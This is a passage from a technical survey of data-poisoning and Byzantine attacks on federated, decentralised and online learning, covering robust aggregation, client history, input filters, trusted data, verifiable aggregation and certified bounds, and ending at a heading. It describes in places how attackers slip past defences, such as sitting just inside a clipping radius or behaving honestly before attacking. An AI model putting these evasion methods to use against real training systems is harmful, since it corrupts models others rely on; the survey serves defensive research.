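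#### Where the result stops applying

The theorems give a rough test for choosing a rule. The constant factors are the same in the bounds for the mean and for robust rules. Even against a rule with the lowest possible ρ, the plain mean therefore has the better bound if

A/h < 1/(1 − 2ε)

for ε below a third. With a poisoned share of 10%, A can be up to 1.25 times h. With 30%, it can be up to 2.5 times h.

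The advantage disappears if attackers can make A large. A client can do this if it can send arbitrary vectors or supply inputs of any size. Changing only the labels may also be enough if the model predicts numbers instead of classes. In least-squares regression, the gradient grows without limit as the false label moves away from the prediction, so the learner would have to restrict the permitted labels for the argument to apply.

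The results also measure overall error, not the success of targeted attacks. A poisoned client with little influence on the average gradient may still plant a backdoor, as the experiments on freelancers' CVs suggest.

#### Learning without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to decentralised learning, where there is no server. Each participant trains its own model, exchanges it with its neighbours in a network and combines what it receives.

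A robust rule now has to handle the poisoned share among a participant's neighbours, which can be much higher than the share in the whole network. One network in the experiments has ten participants and only one is poisoned, but that one supplies a third of the models that some honest participants combine. When participants' data are very different, the weighted mean has an error of order ε²h², where ε is the poisoned share in the whole network. The best possible guarantee for a broad class of robust rules has the same form but uses the highest local share. In this network, that guarantee is about 11 times the weighted mean's error, ignoring constants.

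Robust rules can also cut the network in two. Suppose the participants form a line with the poisoned one in the middle. If its neighbours ignore its models, the honest participants on one side learn nothing from those on the other. Under label poisoning, the participant in the middle still follows the protocol, so the model it passes on contains useful information from both sides, which averaging preserves.

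In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-100 where each participant had different classes, the weighted mean was the best method on the line and on the network with a local share of one third. It was among the best on a third network, where the local share was only slightly higher than the overall share. With evenly divided data, robust rules did as well or better. The theory requires every participant, including the poisoned ones, to combine and pass on models correctly. An attacker who controlled the middle participant's software could send anything to both sides, and the weighted mean would not protect against this.

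## Defences that use earlier rounds, filters or trusted data

A robust rule limits how far malicious clients can move the model in one round. But they can repeat a small deviation every round, keeping it within the normal noise of honest updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that these deviations stop any rule without memory from converging fully.

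### The lower bound for rules without memory

The theorem covers every method that would give the same result if someone shuffled the clients' names in each round. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all of this kind, because they use only the current updates and treat all clients alike. Let σ² be the variance of an honest client's gradient and μ the curvature of the loss. For every such method, there is a problem on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by an amount of order

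εσ²/μ

All honest clients in this problem draw their data from the same distribution. The proof requires at least 4(1 + ln T) malicious clients for T rounds, so 60 are enough for a million rounds.

The proof compares two cases that look the same to the server. The mean-estimation example can illustrate it, with 1,000 clients that each report on one number per round:

- In the first case, all the clients are honest. Each number is 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, so the true mean is 0.1.
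- In the second case, the honest clients' numbers are always 0, so the true mean is 0. But 60 clients are malicious, and in each round about ten of them use a 10 instead.

In both cases, the server receives about ten values of 10 and 990 values of 0 per round. A server without memory can't distinguish the two cases, so its answer is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. The malicious clients send ordinary data and don't need to see the model, so the bound applies even to a static data poisoner.

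A server that keeps records can easily tell the cases apart. After 1,000 rounds, each client in the first case has sent a 10 about ten times, while in the second case each malicious client has sent it about 167 times and the honest clients have never sent it.

Larger batches would also help, because they reduce the noise in which an attacker can hide. But Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, calculate that the number of examples in each batch would need to be proportional to the total number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, each client would compute on the order of 100 million gradients instead of 10,000.

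Memory doesn't remove the error floor caused by heterogeneity. Noise averages out over time, but lasting differences between honest clients' data don't.

### Client momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues' solution is for each client to do the averaging. Instead of its latest gradient gₖ(t), client k sends its momentum:

mₖ(t) = (1−β)gₖ(t) + βmₖ(t−1)

The parameter β is between 0 and 1, and the average covers roughly the last 1/(1−β) gradients. If the model changes slowly, averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to about 0.23σ with β = 0.9, and to 0.07σ with β = 0.99.

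A malicious client can ignore the formula and send anything, but it must now stay closer to the honest updates to avoid detection. Suppose it can safely deviate by 1.5 standard deviations of the honest updates. Momentum with β = 0.99 reduces that deviation from 1.5σ to about 0.11σ per round, where σ is the standard deviation without momentum.

The server then combines the momentum vectors with a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which starts from the previous round's result v(t−1):

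1. The server calculates the difference between each client's vector and v(t−1).
2. It shortens any difference longer than a limit τ to length τ.
3. It averages the differences and adds the average to v(t−1).

Each malicious client can therefore move the result by at most τ/n from the old centre, and all of them together by at most ετ. The computation grows linearly with the number of clients, whereas Krum's grows quadratically because it compares every pair.

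Centred clipping also lets unusual honest clients keep some influence. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before, with 16 honest clients and one image per batch. The median and the geometric median reached only 75% accuracy because they ignored all but the two most common classes, which together made up 75% of the data. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean didn't have this problem.

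#### What the guarantee covers

With client momentum and a suitable robust rule, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

√((σ²/T) × (1/n + ε))

This shrinks to zero as T grows, so the floor disappears. With 100 clients, a malicious share of 10% raises the term in the second bracket from 0.01 to 0.11, so the learner needs about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as without an attack.

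The theorem allows malicious clients to see and react to everything the honest clients compute, but it assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout and that the honest clients' data comes from one distribution. A small gradient also doesn't mean the model is at the right minimum. In the earlier example with two minima, the gradient is zero at both, so an attacker who moves the model from one to the other early in training doesn't violate the bound.

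The constants are large too. The proof for centred clipping covers malicious shares up to 10%, where its bound on the error is 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues say they didn't try to optimise the constants, so the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments. They trained a ResNet-20 network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them malicious (11 in one attack). Momentum generally improved every rule they tested, and centred clipping did best in almost all cases.

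A later paper, *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022), reports that attackers can defeat centred clipping. One weakness is that an attacker can work out the centre v(t−1) from the last two models. The server doesn't shorten vectors within distance τ of that centre, so the attacker can place its own just inside that distance, in whatever direction does the most harm.

### Keeping a record of each client

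The server can also add up each client's deviations over many rounds to identify malicious clients and exclude them. Suppose an honest client's deviations are independent between rounds, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, while a malicious client adds a shift of 0.2 in every round. After 25 rounds, the shifts add up to 5, which is also the typical size of an honest client's total deviation. After 2,500 rounds, they add up to 500, compared with about 50 for an honest client.

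SafeguardSGD, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps records of this kind for each client and filters out clients whose records are too far from the median. According to Dorfman and colleagues, the records cover a window of rounds, and the server resets them when each window ends. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove convergence to a local minimum. This is stronger than Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee, which allows the model to stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. However, Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed limit on the noise in each gradient, which excludes even normally distributed noise.

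A malicious client can exploit the window by behaving well at first, which keeps its total small and lets it attack harder for a few rounds before the total stands out. The filter still limits the damage per window, but in a problem with two minima, a short burst may be enough to move the model from one to the other. Excluding suspects permanently would stop them from returning after a reset, but Karimireddy and colleagues consider this very risky because the server may mistake an honest client for a malicious one.

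In FLDetector (2022), the server predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the change in the shared model, then flags clients whose updates have been unusually far from the predictions over recent rounds. A client that trains normally on a fixed poisoned dataset can be as predictable as an honest one, so this check is better suited to gradient attacks whose updates vary erratically. A client that behaves honestly at first also lowers its average prediction error, which may delay detection when it begins to attack.

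### When different clients become malicious

Defences that use records or momentum rely on a client's past behaviour as a guide to its present behaviour. Dorfman and colleagues study attackers who lose control of some clients and gain control of others. If this happens in every round, no method can guarantee convergence. In the example with 1,000 clients, every client would then send a 10 about equally often, and the records would look the same in both cases.

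An attacker who changes clients less often can also cause trouble, because a client's momentum may still contain the attacker's vector after the client becomes honest again. With β = 0.99, a vector 1,000 times the normal length takes nearly 700 rounds to shrink to normal length. If an attacker controls 5% of the clients at a time and moves to a new 5% every 50 rounds, the remains of these vectors could affect well over half of all clients.

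A defence with a shorter memory recovers faster. The table uses Dorfman and colleagues' formulas, without constant factors, for how many rounds of history each method needs.

| Method | Length of history | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByzantineSGD, an earlier record-based method | T | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^(5/8) | 316 | 5,623 |
| Client momentum | √T | 100 | 1,000 |
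| DynaBRO, on average | ln T | 9 | 14 |

DynaBRO is Dorfman and colleagues' own method. It gets most of the benefit of large batches while usually computing small ones:

1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each client computes gradients on batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples.
3. The server applies a robust rule separately to each batch size. This gives three combined gradients, A₁, A₂ and A₃.
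4. It updates the model with A₁ + 2^J(A₃ − A₂), or with A₁ alone if 2^J is larger than T.

Large values of J are rare, but the factor 2^J compensates. When the differences are averaged over J, everything cancels except the combined gradient for the largest permitted batch. The update therefore has as little bias as if every client had used a batch of that size each round. With T = 10,000, a client computes only about 20 gradients per round on average.

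A client could become malicious while computing a large batch, so DynaBRO includes an extra filter against the large errors this could cause. Dorfman and colleagues prove that DynaBRO converges nearly as fast as the best methods for a fixed set of malicious clients, as long as the set changes in no more than about √T of the T rounds, or about 100 in 10,000. With more changes, the error bound grows in proportion to their number. The guarantee requires all clients to draw data from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover hospitals with different kinds of patients.

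Defences based on history are even harder to apply to phones, because the malicious phones change almost every round and many phones never return. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many clients. But registration doesn't give the server a history for a phone that takes part only once. History-based defences work better with a few organisations that join every round.

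### Checks that don't depend on reputation

An attacker gains little from behaving well first if the defence ignores old behaviour, as Hu and Duan's check against infrequent attacks in continual learning does. In that setting, a large change in the model may mean that the latest task is poisoned, or that a clean task is correcting the damage from an earlier one.

Their score removes the effect of all but the last two tasks. For a model with one parameter w and a constant penalty for moving, each update is

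w(t) = c w(t−1) + (1−c)u(t)

where u(t) is the value that fits task t best. Their score then simplifies to the distance between u(t) and u(t−1), which the learner can calculate from the last two changes in the model:

|[w(t) − w(t−1)] − c[w(t−1) − w(t−2)]| / (1−c)

Suppose c = 0.9, the correct value is 0, and an old attack has left the model at 5. Two clean tasks move it to 4.5 and then 4.05. Both changes are large, but the score is |−0.45 + 0.45|/0.1 = 0, so there is no alarm. If the second task is instead poisoned and its best-fit value is −3, the model moves from 4.5 to 3.75 and the score is 3.

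However, an attacker who shifts many tasks in a row could increase the shift in steps too small to trigger the alarm. Hu and Duan's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it applies only to infrequent attacks.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, address federated clients that alternate between honest and malicious updates to gain trust. Their server also judges each round afresh, but it must know at least two clients that are certainly honest. It works in three stages:

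1. The server reduces every update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most. It groups nearby updates, using the distance between two known honest clients to decide what counts as near. It keeps the honest group and any isolated updates, which might come from honest clients with unusual data.
2. A generative model creates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group.
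3. The server groups the real and artificial updates together. The artificial ones can form bridges that connect isolated honest updates to the main group. The server then averages only the real updates in that group.

This avoids the problems of always splitting clients into two groups and discarding the smaller one, which throws away honest updates in rounds without an attack and keeps the wrong group when most clients are malicious. Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier defences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset, with both low and high shares of malicious clients.

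A malicious client could still stay inside the honest group by making only small changes in every round. Reducing each update to two numbers may also hide a shift spread thinly over many parameters. The defence fails if an attacker takes over the clients that the server uses as its reference.

### Filters on incoming data

When the learner receives the examples themselves, it can reject suspicious ones before they affect the model. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analyse four such filters for logistic regression:

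- The norm filter accepts an input x if its length is at most R.
- The labelling oracle lets outsiders supply inputs but not labels. A trusted person or program adds the labels.
- The centroid filter accepts an example if it lies within a distance τ of the average input for its class.
- The slab filter also compares an example with its class average, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.

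The learner calculates the class averages from clean data before the stream starts, and the attacker can't change them. If the learner kept updating them from the stream, an attacker could gradually shift them, as in Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector.

#### Easy, hard and intermediate cases

The attacker knows the filter, can insert examples anywhere in the stream and wants to reach a target model θ†. In logistic regression, an example with input x and label −1 has the same effect as one with input −x and label +1. Wang and colleagues therefore rewrite every permitted example so that its label is +1. Each update then moves the model in the direction of the rewritten input.

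The attack is easy if the filter accepts short inputs that point from the current model towards the target θ†. The attacker sends one, looks at the new model and repeats, adjusting the input's length to avoid overshooting. The number of examples needed to get within a distance e of θ† is proportional to log(‖θ†‖/e), so each extra digit of accuracy requires about the same number of additional examples.

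The attack is impossible if all the permitted inputs lie in a convex region that contains no point in the required direction. The model's total movement is a sum of positive multiples of permitted inputs. Dividing that sum by the total of the multipliers gives a weighted average of the inputs, which must lie inside the region because the region is convex. The model therefore can't move in a direction that misses the region, however many examples the attacker sends.

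In the intermediate cases, the filter permits inputs in the right direction but not arbitrarily short ones. The attack can then be anything from impossible to fast, depending on the details.

The norm filter is always in the easy category because it accepts short inputs in every direction. A smaller R slows the attack but rejects more clean data. The labelling oracle can be a much stronger defence. For instance, if the correct labels follow a linear rule, every correctly labelled example pushes the model towards agreement with that rule, so an attacker who starts from a model of zero can't reach the reversed rule.

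How well the centroid and slab filters work depends on their thresholds. Suppose inputs have 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a class, and the two class averages are on opposite sides of the origin, each 2 away from it. A typical clean input is then about 10 away from its class average. A centroid filter loose enough to accept such an input also accepts inputs on the wrong side of the origin, so the attack is easy. A slab filter measures distance from the class average only along the line between the two averages. It can limit that distance to 2 and still keep about 95% of normally distributed clean data. No accepted example is then on the wrong side, so the attacker can't reverse the model.

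In experiments on four datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the slab filter could block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. But the target in these tests was the clean model with its direction reversed, which is the kind of target a slab filter blocks best. The filter restricts movement in other directions only through an overall limit on length.

#### When clean data can undo the damage

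Wang and colleagues also studied attackers who know only the past and must act at fixed positions in the stream. These attackers want the model to make mistakes throughout training, so how fast the model learns matters as well as how fast they can poison it.

In one example, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. If the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, it can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples, because one clean example is enough to correct the model. In another, inputs have 10,000 coordinates, and each clean example carries information about only one of them, while a poisoned example can affect them all. With the same budget, an attacker that can choose the positions of its poisoned examples can make the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples, with probability above 99%.

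The experiments followed the same pattern. With 10% of the stream poisoned, errors were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on film reviews with 100 features. On the reviews, attacks on weakly defended learners could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples. The slab filter worked best on all four datasets, and the best thresholds usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean data. Stricter filters rejected so many clean examples that learning slowed.

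### Trusted reference data

In federated learning, the server can't filter examples because it never receives them. It can instead collect a small trusted dataset of its own, as in BR-DRAG, and compare the clients' updates with an update trained on that. FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this in every round:

1. The server sends out the current model and also trains a copy on its trusted data, which gives a reference update g₀.
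2. It gives each client a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between the client's update and g₀. If the cosine is negative, the score is zero.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of g₀.
4. It takes the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by the trust scores.

Suppose two honest updates point 30 degrees to one side of g₀ and 45 degrees to the other, so their scores are 0.87 and 0.71. A malicious update 1,000 times as long as g₀ points 80 degrees away from it. The malicious update scores 0.17 and the server shortens it to the length of g₀, so it moves the average by about 12% of that length. An update pointing in the opposite direction to g₀ would have no effect.

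The scores don't depend on how many clients agree with each other, so the server can calculate them even when most clients are malicious. But an attacker can push the model sideways within the permitted angle in every round. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that attackers can get past direction-based defences by imitating the direction of honest updates.

Someone has to collect and check the trusted data, although the operator may have chosen federated learning because it can't collect the clients' data. Anyone who poisons the small trusted dataset can influence every trust score.

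The trusted data also determine which clients count as normal. Suppose a group of hospitals trains a diagnostic model and the trusted scans all come from adults. A children's hospital may send honest updates that point in a different direction from the server's update, and FLTrust would give them little or no weight. The model could then perform badly on children while scoring well on the server's data. To avoid this, the server would need trusted data from every group whose updates might look unusual.

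### Verification and its limits

Most of these defences require the server to inspect each client's update. Updates can reveal private information about the clients' data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum. For example, two clients with updates of 3 and 5 might agree on a random number, such as 100. The first adds it and sends 103, and the second subtracts it and sends −95. The server learns that the total is 8 but not what either client contributed.

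Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the clients' updates, so it can't find a median, keep a record of each client or calculate trust scores. Cryptographic methods can make the necessary comparisons on hidden values, but they require much more computation and communication. Karimireddy and colleagues say that a single step of centred clipping works with secure aggregation, since the server needs only a sum. The clients would then have to clip their own updates, and the server would need proof that malicious clients had done so.

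Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, tackle a different problem: the server itself may cheat, for example by leaving out an honest client. In their system, outsiders can check that the server applied its robust rule correctly without seeing any client's update:

1. Each client rescales its update to a standard length and publishes a commitment to every entry and to the original length. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because it hides a value but prevents the client from changing it later. The client also sends the values themselves to the server.
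2. The server adds up the rescaled updates to get a reference direction and calculates the cosine between each client's update and this reference.
3. It accepts updates whose cosine reaches a public threshold, and averages them at their original lengths.
4. It publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it calculated the cosines, applied the threshold and averaged the accepted updates correctly.

The proofs cover every valid submission in the round, so the server can't secretly drop or replace one. They also don't reveal which clients the server rejected, or how many. Lesaignoux and colleagues point out that this gives an adaptive attacker less feedback for crafting updates close to the threshold. The attacker can still see the next model, though, which PoisonedFL uses to check whether its updates are getting past the defence.

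The guarantee depends on a public record that nobody can alter and on a way to stop clients from submitting twice. If the server might collude with a client, the clients must also prove that they rescaled their updates correctly. The server sees all the updates, so the system doesn't provide secure aggregation.

#### Accuracy and cost

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose a rule based on cosines because the median and Krum need sorting and pairwise comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove. They tested the rule with 20 or 30 clients on three datasets, using six attacks and several proportions of malicious clients. On average, its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower than that of plain averaging with no attack. The median lost 2.8 points and Krum lost 4.1, even though they gave Krum the true number of malicious clients. FLAegis, their earlier method without proofs, lost 1.8 points,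 so restricting the rule to operations that take less computation to prove lowered accuracy by about one point.

These attacks weren't designed around the new rule. With the threshold of 0.903 that Lesaignoux and colleagues used in their timing tests, an update can point about 25 degrees away from the reference and still pass. The cosine also doesn't depend on an update's length, so an operator would need a suitable limit on the original lengths to stop one accepted client from dominating the average.

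At the scale Lesaignoux and colleagues tested, the server could generate the proofs, and others could check them, within minutes. The proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. The time and storage needed for the largest proofs grow in proportion to the number of clients multiplied by the number of parameters. The researchers suggest that hospitals training on medical scans could accept minutes or even hours of extra computation, because collecting the scans takes much longer.

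The proofs cover only how the server handled the updates it received. Suppose a hospital deliberately mislabels some of its scans, trains on them with the standard software and commits to the result. If its update passes the threshold, the server must include it, and the proof will correctly show that the server followed the rule. Even the proofs of valid data that Boudou and colleagues suggest wouldn't reveal the false labels, because someone would have to compare the labels with the patients' actual diagnoses.

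## Bounds that hold against every adaptive attacker

Experiments can show that a defence stopped certain attacks, but not that it will stop new ones. Centred clipping, for example, did well in its first tests, but a later paper reported attacks that defeat it. A certificate is a proven upper bound on the damage that any attacker within stated limits can do, even with an attack nobody has thought of. The limits might be that the attacker poisons at most 5% of the data and uses only values between −10 and 10. If an attacker exceeds them, the certificate no longer applies.

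A known attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the most damaging known attack lowers accuracy to 80% and a certificate guarantees at least 60%, the worst case is between 60% and 80%. A low guarantee doesn't prove that the learner is weak, because the lower bound may be loose.

The convergence theorems for robust aggregation also give upper bounds, but these often omit constant factors or depend on quantities an operator doesn't know, such as how much honest clients differ. The methods below are meant to produce a numerical bound for a particular learner.

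### Training as a Markov decision process

Bose and colleagues describe their method as the first general framework for certifying learners against attackers who react during training. Like Zhang and colleagues, they treat the attack as a Markov decision process, but their state is only the current model θ, and the attacker incurs no penalty for changing the data. The only limits on the attacker are the share ε and the permitted set of points. That set might reflect an outlier filter or the way the learner rescales its inputs.

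At each step, the attacker earns a reward ℓ(θ) that measures the damage, such as the squared error of an estimate. It wants the highest possible average reward over a very long run. There are infinitely many strategies, so nobody can check them one by one. Bose and colleagues instead choose a function λ that assigns a number to every model. They prove that the attacker's long-run average can't exceed

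C = the largest value of ℓ(θ) + E[λ(next model)] − λ(θ)

over all models θ and all permitted points.

A short argument shows why this works when λ is never negative. The last two terms are the expected rise in λ during one step. By the definition of C, the damage at any step plus the expected rise in λ is at most C, whatever the attacker has seen and whatever it sends. When we add this up over T steps, the intermediate values of λ cancel, so the average damage is at most

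C + λ(starting model)/T

The extra term goes to zero as T grows. The inequality holds separately at every step, so the bound holds even if the attacker uses the whole training history to choose each point.

The published proof instead writes the search for the worst strategy as a linear program over long-run distributions of models, with λ as the dual variable. It considers only attackers who apply one fixed rule to the current model, because in this kind of process some such rule does as well as any other strategy. It also assumes that training settles into a stable long-run distribution and that the update rule stays the same, which excludes a learning rate that falls over time.

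Every λ gives a valid bound, but most of these bounds are useless. For example, if λ is zero everywhere, C is the damage done by the worst possible model. The practical problem is to find a λ that makes C small and the maximum feasible to calculate.

### A ceiling for the running example

The following calculation is original to this report; Bose and colleagues didn't publish it. It uses the mean-estimation example with random turns, where η = 0.1, ε = 0.05, the clean numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and the poisoned values lie between −10 and 10. The damage is the squared error θ², and λ(θ) = pθ² for some p > 0.

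After a clean number, the average squared estimate is 0.81θ² + 0.01. After a poisoned value a, it is (0.9θ + 0.1a)². Weighting these by 0.95 and 0.05 gives

E[next θ²] = 0.81θ² + 0.009aθ + 0.0005a² + 0.0095

The quantity to maximise is θ² + p × E[next θ²] − pθ², which equals

(1 − 0.19p)θ² + 0.009paθ + 0.0005pa² + 0.0095p

The attacker makes this as large as possible by sending 10 when θ is positive and −10 when it is negative. If r is the distance of θ from 0, the expression becomes

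(1 − 0.19p)r² + 0.09pr + 0.0595p

This has a maximum only if p is above 1/0.19, or about 5.26. Otherwise, it grows without limit as r increases. The maximum is then

C = 0.0081p² / (4(0.19p − 1)) + 0.0595p

The best choice is p ≈ 7.3, which gives C = 0.28 + 0.43 = 0.71. Other values give valid but weaker bounds, such as 0.88 for p = 6 and 0.82 for p = 10.

| Attacker | Long-run mean squared error | Square root |
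|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 0.23 |
| Sends 10 every time | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Any adaptive attacker | At most 0.71 | At most 0.84 |

Always sending 10 gives a mean squared error of 0.55, of which 0.25 comes from the average shift of 0.5 and 0.30 from fluctuation. The bound for adaptive attackers is 0.71, so watching the model can raise the error by less than a third. The true worst case is probably below 0.71, because the bound would be exact only if the estimate always stayed 0.84 away from 0, and the estimate moves with every new number.

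### Choosing the learner's settings

An operator can use the bound to compare settings before training. In the running example, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the bound from 0.71 to 0.30, but it also makes the estimate respond about ten times more slowly to genuine changes in the data.

Regularisation pulls the parameters towards zero. With a regularisation strength σ, the update becomes

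θ(t+1) = (1 − η − ησ)θ(t) + ηz(t)

Setting σ = 1 and keeping η at 0.1 lowers the ceiling to 0.28. This adds no bias here only because the clean mean is 0. If that mean were 1, the estimate would settle at 0.5 even without an attacker.

Bose and colleagues formalise this compromise. They choose the settings that minimise

(loss without an attack) + κ × (certificate)

where κ sets how much the operator cares about attacks. Both terms depend on the clean distribution, which an online learner doesn't know in advance. They therefore average over other distributions that should resemble it. The chosen settings may carry over to a new stream, but a certificate calculated for one distribution doesn't certify the learner on another.

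They also tune added noise in the same way, but the theory for this is less convincing. In their bound for mean estimation, noise appears only in a term that raises the certificate. In the running example, adding noise with variance 1 to every incoming number also raises the ceiling, from 0.71 to 0.79. Yet they report that tuned noise significantly reduced the error under attack when estimating means in 20 dimensions, which the bound doesn't explain. They tuned the noise on ten random normal distributions and tested it on 50 others.

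#### Linear classifiers

For classification, Bose and colleagues certify a linear model trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθ·x), plus regularisation. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a certificate of 0.3 on the average loss guarantees a long-run error rate of at most 30%. The exact maximum of the average loss is too hard to calculate because an example moves the model only if its margin is at most 1. Their proof replaces these yes-or-no conditions with values between 0 and 1, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

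They tested the method on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. A pretrained ResNet-18 network turned each image into features, which they reduced to 30 dimensions. For MNIST, they tuned the learner on pairs such as 4 against 9 and tested it on 1 against 7. They also applied the method to HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings of language-model responses, where a linear model predicted helpfulness and correctness ratings from features computed by the language model BERT.

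Three attacks gave lower bounds on the worst-case loss. Two used the current parameters to adjust a poisoned example, in one large step or several small ones, to increase the loss. The third flipped labels. The loss under attack always stayed below the certificate, as it must if the certificate is correct. The tuned settings also had lower certificates than the comparison settings, but Bose and colleagues chose the comparison settings arbitrarily, so the baseline is weak.

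Bose and colleagues kept the deep networks in these experiments fixed while training the linear model. They leave deep learning for future work, so their framework doesn't yet certify fine-tuning a whole language model on user feedback, the practice that motivated it.

### Keeping every reachable model inside an interval

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify neural networks by calculating a range for every parameter alongside ordinary training:

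1. At the start, the lower and upper limits of each parameter both equal its starting value.
2. For each batch, the method calculates how small and how large each example's gradient could be for any model within the limits. It does this for the clean example and for every permitted change to it.
3. For each parameter separately, it assumes that the attacker alters the n examples that could move that parameter most.
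4. It widens the limits to include every update that this allows.

After training, a prediction is certified if every model within the final limits predicts the same class. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples whose predictions are both certified and correct.

In their comparison of earlier work, Bose and colleagues list this method among those that don't cover attackers who react to the model. Sosnin and colleagues say it does cover them, and their proof supports this. The limits at each step contain every model the attacker could have produced so far, and the next update allows for every permitted change to the batch, so the limits hold whatever the attacker has seen. They also hold if the attacker alters the same example differently each time the learner uses it.

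The certificate holds only if the attacker poisons at most n examples in every batch. If the attacker controls each example independently with probability ε = 0.05, a batch of 1,000 contains 50 poisoned examples on average, and nearly half of all batches would exceed n = 50. Setting n = 80 would cover almost all batches but give a weaker certificate.

#### Why the intervals grow

The mean-estimation example shows the main weakness. Suppose that every clean number is 0, each batch has 100 numbers, and the attacker can replace five of them with values between −10 and 10. The average number in a batch is then between −0.5 and 0.5. If the current limits are −u and u, the average gradient is between −u − 0.5 and u + 0.5. The method combines the highest current estimate with the lowest gradient, so the new upper limit is

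u + 0.1(u + 0.5) = 1.1u + 0.05

But the lowest gradient occurs when the estimate is at its lower limit, and no estimate can be at both limits at once. A real estimate of u would move back towards 0. This report calculated how quickly the error accumulates:

| Steps | Highest estimate the attacker can reach | Upper limit from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 58 |

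The last figure is useless because the estimate always stays between −10 and 10. Sosnin and colleagues likewise note that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual. Larger batches help because n altered examples have less influence on each average.

#### Model sizes, budgets and running times

Training while calculating the limits usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. The basic version needs the same order of computation as ordinary training. A tighter version needs more for wide networks, because its computation per example grows with the cube of the layer width.

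The networks in the experiments were small, or only their last layers trained:

- A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons predicted household electricity use, with batches of 10,000. The guarantees weakened as the network got wider or deeper.
- An image network with two small convolutional layers and a layer of 100 neurons sorted retinal scans into normal and abnormal. Only the dense layer trained while the network learned to recognise a new disease. In batches of 6,000, the attacker could alter up to 600 scans.
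- A network that predicts steering angles from camera images retrained its dense layers on a video with difficult lighting. One test allowed small changes to the labels of 300 examples.

With about 600 false labels per batch, the certified accuracy for the retinal scans fell to the level of the original network, before it learned the new disease. If the attacker could instead change every pixel by up to 0.02, about 500 altered scans were enough. Beyond those points, the certificate can't rule out that the additional training made the network worse. Guarantees were also weaker for problems with more than two classes.

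*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the interval method to the related problems of differential privacy and unlearning (removing the influence of particular records from a model).

### Finding the exact worst case

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) remove the looseness by writing the entire training run as one optimisation problem. Its variables include a 0-or-1 choice for whether the attacker alters each example, the altered values, and every parameter at every step. The constraints are the training equations, and the objective is the damage to the final model.

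A solver for such problems searches for solutions, each of which is a real attack, and also computes an upper bound on the damage any attack can do. If the best attack it finds reaches that bound, the worst case is known exactly. If time runs out first, the bound is still a valid certificate.

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study attackers who change training labels to alter the prediction for one test input. They prove that computing a dataset's exact robustness to this attack is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. No known method solves every case efficiently as the dataset grows, and one is unlikely to be found.

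All the models in the 2026 experiments had a single linear layer, and each problem had a limit of one hour on eight processor threads.

| Dataset | Training examples | Attacker's budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | Replaces 8 examples | Tighter formulations and a search for good attacks greatly shortened the time to an exact answer |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | Changes 50 labels by up to 0.5 | The best attack made the training loss oscillate |
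| Halfmoons (two curved clusters) | 100 | Flips labels | Exact answers for up to 5 flips, and valid bounds for more |

Earlier methods, including interval methods, certified 0% accuracy in these tests. Interval methods work better with large batches, but these datasets are very small.

Sosnin and colleagues say that their threat model includes attackers who react during training. The certificate applies to one starting model and one fixed order of the data, both of which the attacker knows. As with Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, watching training therefore gives the attacker no advantage if the learner uses each example once. But the equations allow only one altered version of each example, which the learner sees again on every pass, and the Iris model made four passes. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who can replace the same example with something different on each pass, though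 the interval method does.

### Differential privacy as a certificate

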